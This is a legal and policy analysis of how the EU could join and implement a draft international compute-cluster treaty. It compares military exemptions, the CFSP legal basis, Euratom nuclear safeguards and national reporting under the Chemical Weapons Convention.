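Suppose a defence ministry runs 2,000 H100s on a military base to analyse satellite images. By the reasoning in La Quadrature du Net, this falls under national law because it is the state's own activity. The classification depends on the workload, so it would make little difference if the ministry kept its servers in a rented hall in Frankfurt. The chips do not make the cluster military either, since they are ordinary commercial products.

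A compute cluster would not always be exempt from reporting just because it belonged to a defence ministry. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on a Slovenian soldier's claim for overtime pay for guard duty (C-742/19). It held that the EU directive on working time excludes only certain military activities, such as operations and operational training, rather than the armed forces as a whole. By analogy, a ministry would have a weaker case for secrecy if its cluster only processed pay and pensions. In practice the Union would struggle to regulate even this cluster, because a law based on the internal market is poorly suited to regulating equipment that a ministry uses for its own administration.

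Suppose a commercial cloud company in Frankfurt owns 10,000 chips and rents 500 of them to an intelligence service. A Union law could require the company to declare all 10,000, because it owns the hardware and sells computing on the market. The declaration would reveal little about the intelligence service, because the draft agreement's register does not list customers. If a treaty also required information about users, as the Centre for Future Generations proposes, Germany could rely on Article 346 to withhold that information for the 500 chips.

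An exemption for the rented chips might reveal more than a full declaration. If the company declared 9,500 chips and the manufacturer's sales records showed 10,000, anyone with both figures could work out the size of the secret contract. A law that made the company declare all its chips but forbade it to name the customer would protect the service better.

Checks on what the chips do would be harder to reconcile with secrecy. Under Article VII of the draft, operators may have to declare their workloads, and the Coalition Technical Body may have some of them rerun to check the declarations. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies and armies may not want their data centres monitored at all. Article VII therefore allows for more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. These concessions apply only to verification, and the sites would still be in the register.

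The third site is a public supercomputer with 5,000 chips. Civilian scientists use four-fifths of its computing time and defence researchers use the rest. Its software assigns jobs to whichever chips are free, so no chips are reserved for defence, and the same chip might run civilian and defence jobs on the same day. If registration depended on the workload, the machine's status could change several times a day, but the draft agreement requires an update only every 90 days.

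The sensible rule is to declare the whole supercomputer and keep its military jobs confidential. This fits the AI Act, which also covers systems with both civilian and military uses. A government could hardly invoke Article 346 to hide the supercomputer's location, since public research centres usually advertise their machines. It would have a better argument if the defence ministry had paid for a separate block of chips that nobody else could use. That block would resemble the cluster on the military base, but under the draft's definition it would still belong to the same covered chip cluster as the rest of the supercomputer, because it is in the same place.

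### The case for treating the treaty as arms control

Even if most clusters are civilian, governments could argue that a compute treaty as a whole belongs to the common foreign and security policy (CFSP). Under Article 24 of the TEU, the Union's competence in this field covers "all questions relating to the Union's security". Much in the draft agreement supports this argument. Its preamble recalls earlier arms control and nonproliferation agreements and is modelled on the preamble of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As precedents for the duty to declare clusters, Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, whose parties listed their warships, and START I, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic arms. They add that other agreements might treat AI data centres as military facilities.

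If the common foreign and security policy (CFSP) were the only legal basis, it would change how the Union joined the treaty, put the reporting duties into law and enforced them. The Council would have to agree unanimously to join, the Union's High Representative for foreign affairs would normally propose the negotiations instead of the Commission, and Parliament's consent would not be required. The Union could not pass a regulation or directive under the CFSP, because Article 24 of the Treaty on European Union rules out legislative acts. It could adopt a decision that bound the governments, but each government would then need its own law to make companies report. The Commission could not normally take a government to the Court of Justice for failing to pass one, since the Court has very limited jurisdiction over the CFSP.

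A government that disliked the treaty could block it or abstain. Under Article 31 of the TEU, a state that abstains and makes a formal declaration does not have to apply a CFSP decision, though it must accept that the decision commits the Union. A neutral country such as Austria might find this attractive, but it would leave another gap in the register of compute clusters across the single market.

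### What the centre-of-gravity cases suggest

To choose between the CFSP and other policies, the Court again looks at a measure's aim and content to find its main purpose or component. Lawyers call this the centre-of-gravity test. An incidental component does not need its own legal basis. The Union may use more than one basis only in exceptional cases, when several components are inseparable and none is incidental.

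The Court took a narrow view of the CFSP in a 2008 case about small arms (C-91/05). The Council had used a CFSP decision to help the Economic Community of West African States enforce a moratorium on small arms and light weapons. The Commission argued that this was development policy. The Court's announcement, *The Court Annuls the Council Decision Supporting the Moratorium on Small Arms* (2008), explains that it annulled the decision for pursuing both CFSP and development policy. Cooper, a former senior EU diplomat, complained that the ruling seemed to rest on an "extraordinarily wide definition of development policy". On the same logic, almost any treaty about dangerous technology could count as economic regulation.

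The ruling supports that view less strongly today. It rested on the old Article 47 of the EU Treaty, as Van Elsuwege (2009) notes in *On the Boundaries between the European Union's First Pillar and Second Pillar*. That article protected the powers of the European Community against the CFSP but did not protect the CFSP. Since 2009, Article 40 of the TEU has protected both equally. A measure with two equally important purposes no longer has to be adopted outside the CFSP just because the Union could also act under another policy.

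Two later cases concerned broad partnership agreements. In *Commission v Council (Accord avec le Kazakhstan)* (2018), the issue was whether the Council needed unanimity to settle the Union's position on the working rules of the agreement's joint bodies. Most of the agreement's 287 articles were on trade and development, but a few dealt with foreign policy, including arms control, non-proliferation and export controls on dual-use goods. The Court held that those few articles were incidental because they only declared what the parties wanted to cooperate on, without determining how. The Council should therefore have decided by qualified majority.

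With Armenia, the Council tried to avoid this result by taking two decisions, one under the CFSP for the nine articles on political dialogue and security, and one for the rest of the 386-article agreement. The Court annulled both in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 2 September 2021* (2021) (C-180/20). France had argued against counting articles, because economic cooperation naturally takes more detail than political dialogue, and had pointed to the conflict in Nagorno-Karabakh. The Court replied that the agreement contained no specific measure to address the conflict, and again found the security articles too vague to be a separate component.

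The Commission could cite these rulings to show that the words "arms control" in a treaty do not make it foreign policy. But the security clauses of a compute treaty would be specific. The draft sets fixed deadlines for registers and inspections, and provides for sanctions and military strikes. In the Armenia case, the Court accepted that clauses can amount to a separate objective if they impose sufficiently extensive obligations, and these clauses probably do.

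A 2016 case about piracy (C-263/14) also supports the governments' position. The Union had made an agreement with Tanzania on the transfer of suspected pirates captured by the Union's naval force. Parliament argued that the agreement also concerned cooperation between courts and police. The Court held that the agreement fell mainly under the CFSP, because the transfers served a naval operation to protect international peace and security.

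Most of the draft agreement has little to do with military operations. Articles IV to IX regulate training, chips and research, which are mainly civilian activities. The Union's trade and internal-market policies can also serve security, as with export controls and parts of the Arms Trade Treaty. A treaty that contained only cluster declarations would therefore have a good chance of staying outside the Common Foreign and Security Policy. The Court considers both aim and content and gives neither priority, so the treaty's security aim would count against this, but its content would be information about commercial hardware.

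The full draft would probably need a CFSP legal basis alongside those for trade and the internal market. The Court does not allow two legal bases whose procedures are incompatible, but Article 218 of the TFEU provides one procedure, with variations, for most international agreements. The Council would have to be unanimous, and Parliament would keep its right of consent, which it loses only if an agreement relates exclusively to the CFSP. The Council used such a combination to sign the agreements with Kazakhstan and Armenia, although the Court later found that the Kazakhstan agreement had not required it.

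Whatever the legal basis for joining the treaty, the ban on legislative acts would not stop the Union from requiring companies to report, because it applies only to the common foreign and security policy (CFSP). Article 40 prevents the Council from using the CFSP to take over matters that belong to other policies. Parliament and the Council could still adopt an internal-market law on commercial clusters, by qualified majority, if that law passed the tests for Article 114. Article 40 would also prevent them from using such a law to decide on sanctions or military action against another country.

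### Would an exemption keep the member states out?

If the treaty's register had to include military clusters, the member states would have to be parties, because the Union cannot promise information that Article 346 allows a government to withhold from it. If the Union joined alone and France withheld the location of a military cluster, France might be acting lawfully under EU law. But the United States and China have not agreed to Article 346, and the Union would be responsible for a gap in the register that it had no power to fill.

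An exemption for military and national security clusters would remove this problem. The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national security, and the Council of the EU approved the convention for the Union alone. The member states might still have to join a compute treaty because of its inspections, but not because of its register.

The other parties would have good reason to refuse a broad exemption. If a state could take a cluster out of the register by calling it military, it could move 100,000 chips to an army base and train a prohibited model there. An exemption that depended on the workload would be even harder to police, since inspectors would have to examine the workload to confirm that it was exempt from inspection. A limit on the number of exempt chips in each country would reduce the risk, but inspectors would still need a way to verify it.

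Negotiators could instead put military clusters in a separate protocol open only to states. START I is a useful model because its parties exchanged site coordinates under a classified agreement. The Union could then join the main treaty and legislate for commercial clusters, while each government sent its military declarations directly to the technical body. The main treaty would have to assign each mixed site, such as the Frankfurt data centre, to either the military or the commercial register, or both might count the same 500 chips.

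## Euratom: operators report to the Commission

Like AI chips, nuclear material has civilian and military uses. European companies have declared their nuclear material to a common institution since the late 1950s. They report to the Commission, which acts for Euratom. The Commission reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not make them from civilian material. National authorities learn what companies have declared but do not have to approve or forward it.

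Euratom began these checks, known as safeguards, largely for the sake of trade. As Mildenstein explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), the United States was the largest supplier of nuclear material in the 1950s and insisted that buyers use its exports only for civilian purposes and keep them traceable. Common supervision was also a way to stop Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

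### Direct duties on operators

The Euratom Treaty itself puts duties on companies, and its safeguards chapter makes the Commission the supervisor. Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use and that operators respect the safeguards obligations Euratom has accepted in international agreements.

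Anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission (Article 78). Operators must also keep records that account for the material they use, produce or transport (Article 79). They must tell their national authorities what they have reported, but no government can delay a declaration. EU law does not require member states to have a national safeguards authority. Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, found that Sweden and Finland had kept theirs, while Germany and Spain had no separate authority.

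The Commission recruits its own inspectors. It must consult a government only before an inspector's first assignment in that country. Under Article 81, inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. The government may send officials to accompany them, as long as this causes no delay. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. Once either order is issued, the national authorities must make sure the inspectors get in.

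Article 83 lists four sanctions against operators, in order of severity. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw benefits such as financial assistance, place a company for up to four months under an outside administrator chosen jointly with the national government, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. The list does not include fines. An appeal normally suspends a sanction until the Court has ruled. If a government tolerates a violation, the Commission can set it a deadline and then go to the Court without the preliminary exchange that EU law usually requires.

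### From a fuel factory to Vienna

The treaty leaves the details to a regulation that the Commission writes and the Council approves. The current one is *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards*, which replaced a 2005 regulation on 6 July 2025.

Suppose a company plans a fuel factory in Germany and expects its first uranium on 1 October 2027. It must send the Commission a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options, so that the designers can allow for cameras, seals and measuring points before construction starts. Newcleo, a reactor developer based in France, has begun this process for a small lead-cooled reactor, according to Abravito's *Newcleo submits its SMR design to Euratom for safeguards assessment*. The fuel company must submit its complete declaration at least 200 days before the first delivery, or by 15 March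 2027.

The Commission writes rules specific to this factory after consulting the company and the German authorities. The rules divide the site into areas where the company can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The IAEA has its own technical arrangements for individual sites. The Council of the European Union's *Statement by the Council and the Commission* (2025) calls an up-to-date IAEA arrangement an important element in deciding on Euratom's rules for a site.

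If the uranium arrives on 12 October, the company must report it to the Commission by 15 November. From then on it files a report every month, even when nothing has changed. Once a year it takes an inventory of all its nuclear material and sends in the results within 30 days. As soon as it has reason to think that material is missing, it must file a special report.

The Commission adds the company's figures to its central accounts, checks them and sends the IAEA a monthly report on changes. The company does not file accounts directly with the IAEA. Article 32 of the regulation expressly allows the Commission to pass on the data. An internal-market law on compute clusters might not be able to authorise such transfers, given the Court's 2006 ruling on airline passengers' data. Euratom avoids this problem because its treaty makes international safeguards part of the Commission's job.

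Euratom's monthly reports are more frequent than the 90-day updates in the draft compute agreement, but Euratom asks less of small holders. It measures material in effective kilograms, which give more weight to material that is closer to use in weapons. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

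400 kg of uranium enriched to 5%: 400 × 0.05² = 1 effective kilogram

1.23 kg of uranium enriched to 90%: 1.23 × 0.9² ≈ 1 effective kilogram

The H100-equivalent works in a similar way for chips.

A national authority may group several small holders and report for them if together they have no more than one effective kilogram. Some holders of small amounts that rarely change may report once a year, but they must still report any change soon after it happens. The European Commission (2025) said when it published the regulation that one aim was to reduce the burden on such users. A similar rule would suit a physics department with three AI servers, which could report through a national office that already had the servers' serial numbers.

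Euratom also requires companies to notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material for export from the Union. Shipments of that size between France and another EU country also need advance notice, because France has nuclear weapons, but shipments between EU countries without nuclear weapons do not.

Some material also comes with conditions from the country that supplied it. Euratom has nuclear cooperation agreements with nine countries, including the United States, and companies use codes in their accounts to show which agreement applies to the material. If an export needs the supplier country's consent, the shipment must wait until the Commission confirms that consent. This is Euratom's closest equivalent to the draft compute agreement's approval rule for chip transfers, though that rule also covers domestic transfers.

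### Why Euratom signed beside its members

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. They may conclude the safeguards agreement alone or with other states. According to Mildenstein, the Community's members had asked for the joint option so that they could preserve the Euratom system.

The agreement known as INFCIRC/193, after the number of the IAEA circular that contains it, entered into force in February 1977. Its parties today are the IAEA, Euratom and the 26 EU states without nuclear weapons. In the preamble, which likumi.lv reproduces, the states record that they have assigned powers to common European institutions.

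This mixed agreement binds both the states, which owe the safeguards, and Euratom, which can carry them out. The states had agreed to accept safeguards when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which Euratom is not a party. But the Commission received the operators' accounts and employed the inspectors. If the states had signed alone, they would have promised the IAEA information and cooperation that depended on an institution the agreement did not bind.

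The Court of Justice explained the legal reason in Ruling 1/78, in November 1978. Belgium had asked whether the member states could join a planned IAEA convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage without Euratom. The Court held that they could not, because powers over safeguards had passed to the Community. It also relied on the fact that Euratom is the nominal owner of civil fissile material in the Union, so any loss or misuse concerns it directly. The states still had to take part, because the convention also dealt with matters such as prosecution and extradition.

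The ruling explains why the states could not later have replaced INFCIRC/193 with 26 separate ordinary agreements. It cannot have been the reason for INFCIRC/193's structure, because that agreement entered into force more than a year before the ruling.

The Court added that outsiders did not need to know exactly how Euratom and its members divided their powers. In the later case on the nuclear safety convention, it required a complete declaration of Euratom's competences, but that convention called for one. Under INFCIRC/193, the IAEA's Board of Governors can call on either the Community or a state to take urgent action. If the Board cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council. The parties to a compute treaty could similarly agree to approach the Union and the state together.

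Euratom is not a member of the IAEA. It had taken part only as an observer since 1975, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission to the Council* (2006). An international body can therefore rely on accounts from an organisation that has no vote in it. This would matter for the draft compute agreement, which also gives Europe no vote.

### Two inspectors for one job

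INFCIRC/193 requires the IAEA and Euratom to avoid unnecessary duplication, but for years they did much of the work twice. At sites with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom, largely to observe Euratom's inspectors. At enrichment plants and at sites with fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, they formed joint teams. These were meant to save effort, but Mildenstein concludes that they led to systematic duplication and unnecessary costs.

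In April 1992 the IAEA's director general and the European energy commissioner agreed on the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle is "one job, one person", meaning that one inspector does each task and both organisations use the result. Quality checks allow each organisation to reach its own conclusions. The two organisations also share laboratories and training, and replace inspectors with equipment where they can.

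Some friction remains between the IAEA and Euratom. The IAEA may give only 24 to 48 hours' notice of a random inspection, and Euratom must take part in some of these, so it keeps inspectors on standby. Mildenstein, who works for the Commission, also advises caution in letting the IAEA do jobs without Euratom.

A compute treaty would create this problem only if the Union had its own chip inspectors. If they had to accompany the treaty's inspectors at 24 hours' notice, they would need a similar standby system. The parties should also settle who does which job before inspections start. Euratom and the IAEA took 15 years to agree on their division of work.

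### Where Euratom's powers run out

INFCIRC/193 was designed to check declared material. After inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA wanted more power to look for undeclared material too. The IAEA, Euratom and the 13 non-nuclear-weapon states then in the EU therefore signed an Additional Protocol in Vienna on 22 September 1998. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998) contains the text.

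The Council had approved the protocol for Euratom that June, according to EUR-Lex. But it also needed national ratification, and it entered into force only on 30 April 2004. It divides the declarations as follows.

| Who declares | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Each state | Nuclear fuel research that involves no nuclear material; relevant activities at nuclear sites; production of certain nuclear-related equipment; trade in such equipment; ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle |
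| Euratom | Uranium mines and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium; certain stocks and trade of material not yet ready for fuel production or enrichment; nuclear material exempt from safeguards |
| State and Euratom together | Buildings on nuclear sites and their uses; certain radioactive waste that is no longer under safeguards; clarifications that the IAEA requests |

This division follows the limits of the Euratom Treaty. The treaty's safeguards chapter gives the Commission power over nuclear material and the installations that handle it. A factory that makes parts for enrichment centrifuges may have no nuclear material, so the Commission cannot require it to declare anything under Articles 78 and 79. The Commission does have power over uranium mines, because Article 77 covers ores.

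A nuclear site can fall under both authorities, since it may include workshops or offices without nuclear material. Under the 2025 regulation, the state designates a site representative, who sends the Commission a description of the whole site. The operators are responsible for describing their installations accurately, and the state is responsible for buildings without nuclear material.

Mildenstein sees strong arguments that Euratom's inspectors could also search for undeclared material, because the treaty gives them broad access. She finds it equally plausible that the treaty does not allow this, since its founders did not design Euratom as a classic non-proliferation body. In practice, the Commission has largely kept to nuclear material. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) would have required companies to also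 report some nuclear equipment and technology covered by Euratom's agreements with other countries, but the final regulation left these items out.

Some governments have used side-letters to delegate part of their own declarations to the Commission, mainly on non-nuclear items. These letters let the Commission do the work but do not extend Euratom's legal powers. Under a compute treaty, each member state could likewise be a party and ask the Commission to compile its register, which might help it meet the 120-day deadline. But a side-letter could not oblige a cloud company to report its chips, so each state would still need a law for that.

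The protocol also gives the IAEA wider access to sites, sometimes at less than two hours' notice. Mildenstein calls Euratom's role under the protocol relatively subordinate, because the Commission mostly passes information between the states and the IAEA.

### Nine sanctions in three decades

The Commission has rarely punished operators. Mildenstein counts eight sanction decisions from 1990 to 2006 and cites a ninth from 2021. Eight of the nine were warnings. Operators in the United Kingdom, which left Euratom in 2020, received four of them, and operators in Spain two. The Commission did not publish the texts of two warnings, to sites at Cadarache in France and Harwell in England.

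The exception was the first decision, in August 1990, when the Commission placed a German company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration. The company went to court and lost in 1993. Mildenstein reads the judgment as confirming that the Commission can act against past violations as well as continuing ones.

Most of what the Commission has published concerns bad bookkeeping. Lexaris reproduces a decision, apparently the 1992 warning to the Dounreay site in Scotland, about a plant that recovered uranium from scrap. Inspectors found problems there, and unrecorded transfers continued after the operator modified the plant in August 1991. In 2006 the Commission warned the operator of Sellafield in England about its accounting and reporting. A year earlier, inspectors had found nearly 30 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for there, according to edie, an environmental news site. The Commission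 said it had found no actual loss or diversion of material, and the missing plutonium had not directly prompted the warning.

In *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021), the European Commission warned CTN, a nuclear research centre in Portugal, because it had not submitted a correct and complete declaration of its installation on time and its accounts could not be used to produce a full inventory. The Commission gave CTN three months to report on what it had done to fix these problems.

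Mildenstein connects this warning to an inspection under the Additional Protocol in which the IAEA found undeclared nuclear material. The operator had earlier recorded the material as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, so it no longer appeared in the accounts, but it was still on the site in inadequate storage. Mildenstein does not think the case counts as diversion. The IAEA took no enforcement measures of its own, and the Commission eventually issued the warning. The published summary does not mention the IAEA or the material it found, so the connection rests on her account.

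A company could hide AI chips in the same way, by reporting old servers as scrapped and keeping them. The draft compute agreement's rule on broken chips guards against this, but someone still has to visit the building to find chips missing from the accounts.

### Military material and France

Article 84 forbids discrimination according to the intended use of nuclear material, but it exempts material being specially processed for defence or kept in a military establishment afterwards. In 2005 the Court recognised a much wider exemption, holding that none of the Euratom Treaty applies to military uses of nuclear energy (C-61/03). The Commission had sued the United Kingdom for not sending it data on radioactive waste from Jason, a reactor in Greenwich where the Royal Navy trained its personnel.

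France is now the only Euratom member with nuclear weapons. It must accept Euratom safeguards on its civilian material, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require it to accept IAEA safeguards. It accepts those voluntarily, under a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA that entered into force in September 1981. The Commission reports to the IAEA on civilian material in the French facilities that the agency has selected, and IAEA inspectors visit only certain civilian sites.

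The 2025 regulation does not apply to material or installations that France has assigned to defence. If a French plant handles both civilian material and material that may go to defence, whether at once or at different times, the operator must still declare the plant's technical characteristics and account for all the civilian material. The duty to declare has exceptions for national security if the plant handles both at once.

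These rules would help with a data centre where an army rents a fixed group of chips, but less with a shared supercomputer, where no particular chip is military. The number of countries would also be a problem, because Euratom needs special procedures only for France, while any of the 27 member states might want to keep some of its armed forces' chips secret.

### Which parts would work for compute

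A cluster law could copy Euratom's reporting route, in which companies report to the Commission and the Commission reports to the treaty body. It could also copy the monthly reports, yearly stocktaking and lighter rules for small holders. Another rule worth copying requires the local management of a foreign-controlled installation to fulfil the duties, so an American cloud company with servers in Dublin could not leave the job to its headquarters. Chips are easier to account for than uranium or plutonium because a company can count them and read their serial numbers, whereas much nuclear material has to be weighed and analysed, with some margin of error.

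The legal foundation is much harder to copy. The Euratom Treaty gives the Commission its powers over nuclear material, and no EU treaty has comparable provisions on AI chips. Adding an equivalent chapter would require all the member states to ratify a treaty amendment. Otherwise, Parliament and the Council would have to pass an ordinary law, probably under Article 114 of the TFEU, despite that article's limits. In its 2023 nuclear proposal, the Commission could dismiss the question of subsidiarity in one sentence because Euratom has exclusive competence over safeguards. The Commission would have to argue the point in full for a law on chips.

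An ordinary law would probably also need a different way to force an inspection, because the three-day order from the President of the Court is a special power in the Euratom Treaty. A better model would be competition law, under which the Commission inspects companies with its own staff. If a company resists, national authorities must help the inspectors, and national law may require a judge's permission first.

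Euratom owns fissile material, whereas the Union does not own AI chips. Euratom's ownership is largely formal, since companies have an unlimited right to use the material they hold. But it gave the Court an additional reason in Ruling 1/78 to insist on Euratom's participation, and it makes withdrawing material easier to justify as a sanction. If the Commission took chips from a company, it would be taking the company's own property. The missing treaty basis is a bigger obstacle than the lack of ownership, because the Union regulates many things it does not own but cannot regulate anything without a power to do so.

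Euratom also had far more time than a compute treaty would allow. It had supervised nuclear material for nearly two decades when INFCIRC/193 entered into force. The latest regulation took about a year and a half from proposal to adoption, and companies do not have to use its new forms for monthly reports until October 2028. Under the draft compute agreement, the first registers would be due after 120 days.

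Euratom has its own treaty and inspectors, but it needed its member states' help once the IAEA began to look for undeclared material. A chip register run by the Commission would need their help from the start, because the police who could search for small undeclared clusters work for national governments.

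## The Chemical Weapons Convention: each state declares

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, European companies declare their chemicals to a national office, and the European Commission is not involved in the reporting. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires monitoring of civilian chemicals that could be turned into weapons. It has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 parties, including all 27 EU members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, receives the parties' declarations and sends inspectors to check them.

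The convention is open only to states, so the Union is not a party. The member states joined the convention, wrote the reporting duty into 27 national laws and enforce those laws themselves.

### From the convention to the company

Under Article VI of the convention, "[e]ach State Party shall make annual declarations", as quoted in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2023 and 2024* (2025). The duty falls on governments, which do not own most of the chemicals. Article VII therefore requires each party to pass the necessary laws, including criminal penalties, and to designate a national authority to deal with the OPCW and the other parties. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (1994), the German government gave this obligation as the reason for its implementing law.

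The first declarations were due 30 days after the convention entered into force, compared with 120 days in the draft compute agreement. Germany had its law ready because it had known the text since January 1993. It passed the act in August 1994 and a detailed regulation in November 1996. The US Congress did not pass its implementing act, which Scher and colleagues cite as their main precedent, until about 18 months after the convention entered into force, so American companies had no duty to report when the first declarations were due.

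The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with hardly any peaceful use, including nerve agents such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene. Large producers of many other organic chemicals must also report.

### A German plant's declaration

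Suppose a company in Mannheim expects to use 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2027. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but a chemist could also make mustard gas from it, and it is on Schedule 2 of the Convention. The German reporting duty starts at one tonne.

The company has two deadlines under the Bundesregierung's *Ausführungsverordnung zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (1996), the implementing regulation. By 1 October 2026 it must declare how much thiodiglycol it expects to use in 2027, when and for what purpose. By 15 February 2028 it must declare how much it used, imported and exported. Both declarations identify the operator, the site and the building. If the company's plans change, it must report the change at least 20 days before the new activity starts. A plant that stops using thiodiglycol must keep reporting for three more years.

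The company files its declarations with the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), which runs an online portal for them. According to BAFA's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the office checks the declarations for accuracy and sends the data to the OPCW. Germany's national authority is the Foreign Office, but BAFA handles most of the work with industry. A compute treaty could allow the same division of work, with diplomats answering the technical body's questions and a more technical office collecting the registers.

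In February 2024 Germany added more detailed record-keeping duties. Under the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024), the company in Mannheim must record every movement of its thiodiglycol, draw up a yearly balance and keep its records for five years. BAFA may enter its premises during business hours and examine the accounts.

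### Inspections at civilian and military sites

A plant that uses more than ten tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is also open to routine OPCW inspections. The inspectors check that the declaration is accurate, that nobody has diverted the chemical and that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They must give Germany at least 48 hours' notice. The government's bill for the 2024 act, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (2023), would give the company three hours after the inspectors arrive to produce its records for the current year and the previous three.

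BAFA officials accompany the inspectors to make sure they get the access they are entitled to and to protect the company's trade secrets. The Union has no chemical weapons inspectors of its own, so the duplication that was a problem for Euratom and the IAEA does not arise.

The convention also covers military sites. The German reporting regulation exempts the armed forces, but Germany still has to declare their relevant activities, so the government collects that information internally. For most inspections outside civilian industry, the armed forces' verification centre, rather than BAFA, escorts the inspectors.

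A party that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. If it requested one in Germany, the Foreign Office would decide whether the site was mainly civilian or mainly military. BAFA would lead the escort at a civilian site, and the armed forces' centre would lead it at a military one. Under the 2024 act, the armed forces' centre takes over for any military unit on a mainly civilian site, and BAFA takes over for any civilian company on a mainly military site. This arrangement would suit the data centre in Frankfurt that rents 500 of its 10,000 chips to an intelligence service, because the government could protect that part without exempting the whole building.

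### How national laws differ

Austria puts the duty in its general Foreign Trade Act. According to JUSLINE's *§ 44 AußWG 2011 Meldepflichten* (2011), it applies in principle to anyone who develops, makes, acquires, possesses, stores or passes on chemicals in the law's second and third categories. In Germany, the duty for Schedule 2 chemicals depends on production, processing, use or foreign trade, so a warehouse that only stores thiodiglycol for a customer would have nothing to declare there. Austria also requires a separate report for each concentration of a chemical, according to JUSLINE's *§ 14 1. AußWV 2011 2 Meldepflichten* (2011).

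Companies often sell these chemicals in mixtures, so the duty to declare depends on concentration. Under OPCW decisions, states do not have to declare mixtures with 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or of most Schedule 2 chemicals. For the three most dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, the limit is 1%, or up to 10% for small quantities. Germany uses the 30% and 1% limits, but a state may choose lower ones. A drum of solvent with 20% thiodiglycol could therefore be reportable in one EU country but not in another.

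States also differ in how much trade a company must do before it has to report. The convention applies its thresholds to a country's total trade, and Germany asks companies to report at much lower levels so that BAFA can add up their figures.

| Chemical | German companies report production or use above | German companies report imports or exports above | Convention's threshold for a country's total trade |
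|---|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 100 g | 1 kg |
| Amiton and PFIB (Schedule 2) | 100 kg | 10 kg | 100 kg |
| Other Schedule 2 chemicals | 1 tonne | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes (production only) | 1 tonne | 30 tonnes |

The German approach can still miss some trade. If twelve companies each exported 90 kg of thiodiglycol to France, none would have to report it, although their exports would total more than one tonne. The United Kingdom avoids this by setting no minimum quantity for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). However, this means more paperwork for small traders.

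The convention requires penalties but does not set their size. The German bill provided for fines of up to €20,000 for a missing, late or incorrect declaration, and it turned some minor crimes into administrative offences. Serious violations, such as making Schedule 1 chemicals without a permit, remain crimes. A €20,000 fine may be enough for a chemical company that forgot a form, but it is less than the price of one H100 and would hardly deter a company that wanted to hide a cluster.

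There is less evidence on the capacity of national authorities. Germany has a large chemical industry and is among the most frequently inspected parties, so its officials get a lot of practice. An authority in a country with few declarable plants has the same treaty duties but less opportunity to learn. In November 2024, 128 of the 193 parties sent representatives to the annual meeting of national authorities, where the topics included implementing laws and mismatched trade figures (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW's director-general still reports to its Executive Council on whether states declare on time, most recently in the *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). These problems are worldwide and do not show that any particular EU authority is short of staff.

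### Where Union law still enters

No Union law harmonises the declarations, but exports of the same chemicals fall under the Dual-Use Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which controls goods with both civilian and military uses. If the company in Mannheim sold thiodiglycol to a customer in India, it would need an export licence from BAFA because the chemical is on the regulation's common list. Exporters may also need a licence for unlisted goods that could contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

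If the customer were in Lyon, the company would not need a licence under the regulation, which restricts trade inside the Union only for a few very sensitive items, such as the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. It would still have to declare the sale, because France, like India, is a separate party to the convention. Zoll, the German customs service, confirms that the implementing law also covers imports from other EU members.

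Even this directly binding regulation depends on national law for its penalties, which Article 25 requires each member state to set. The regulation took effect in September 2021 with several new prohibitions and licensing duties, but the German government did not propose penalties for violating them until October 2023. A Union regulation on clusters could leave the same gap if it let each state choose the fines.

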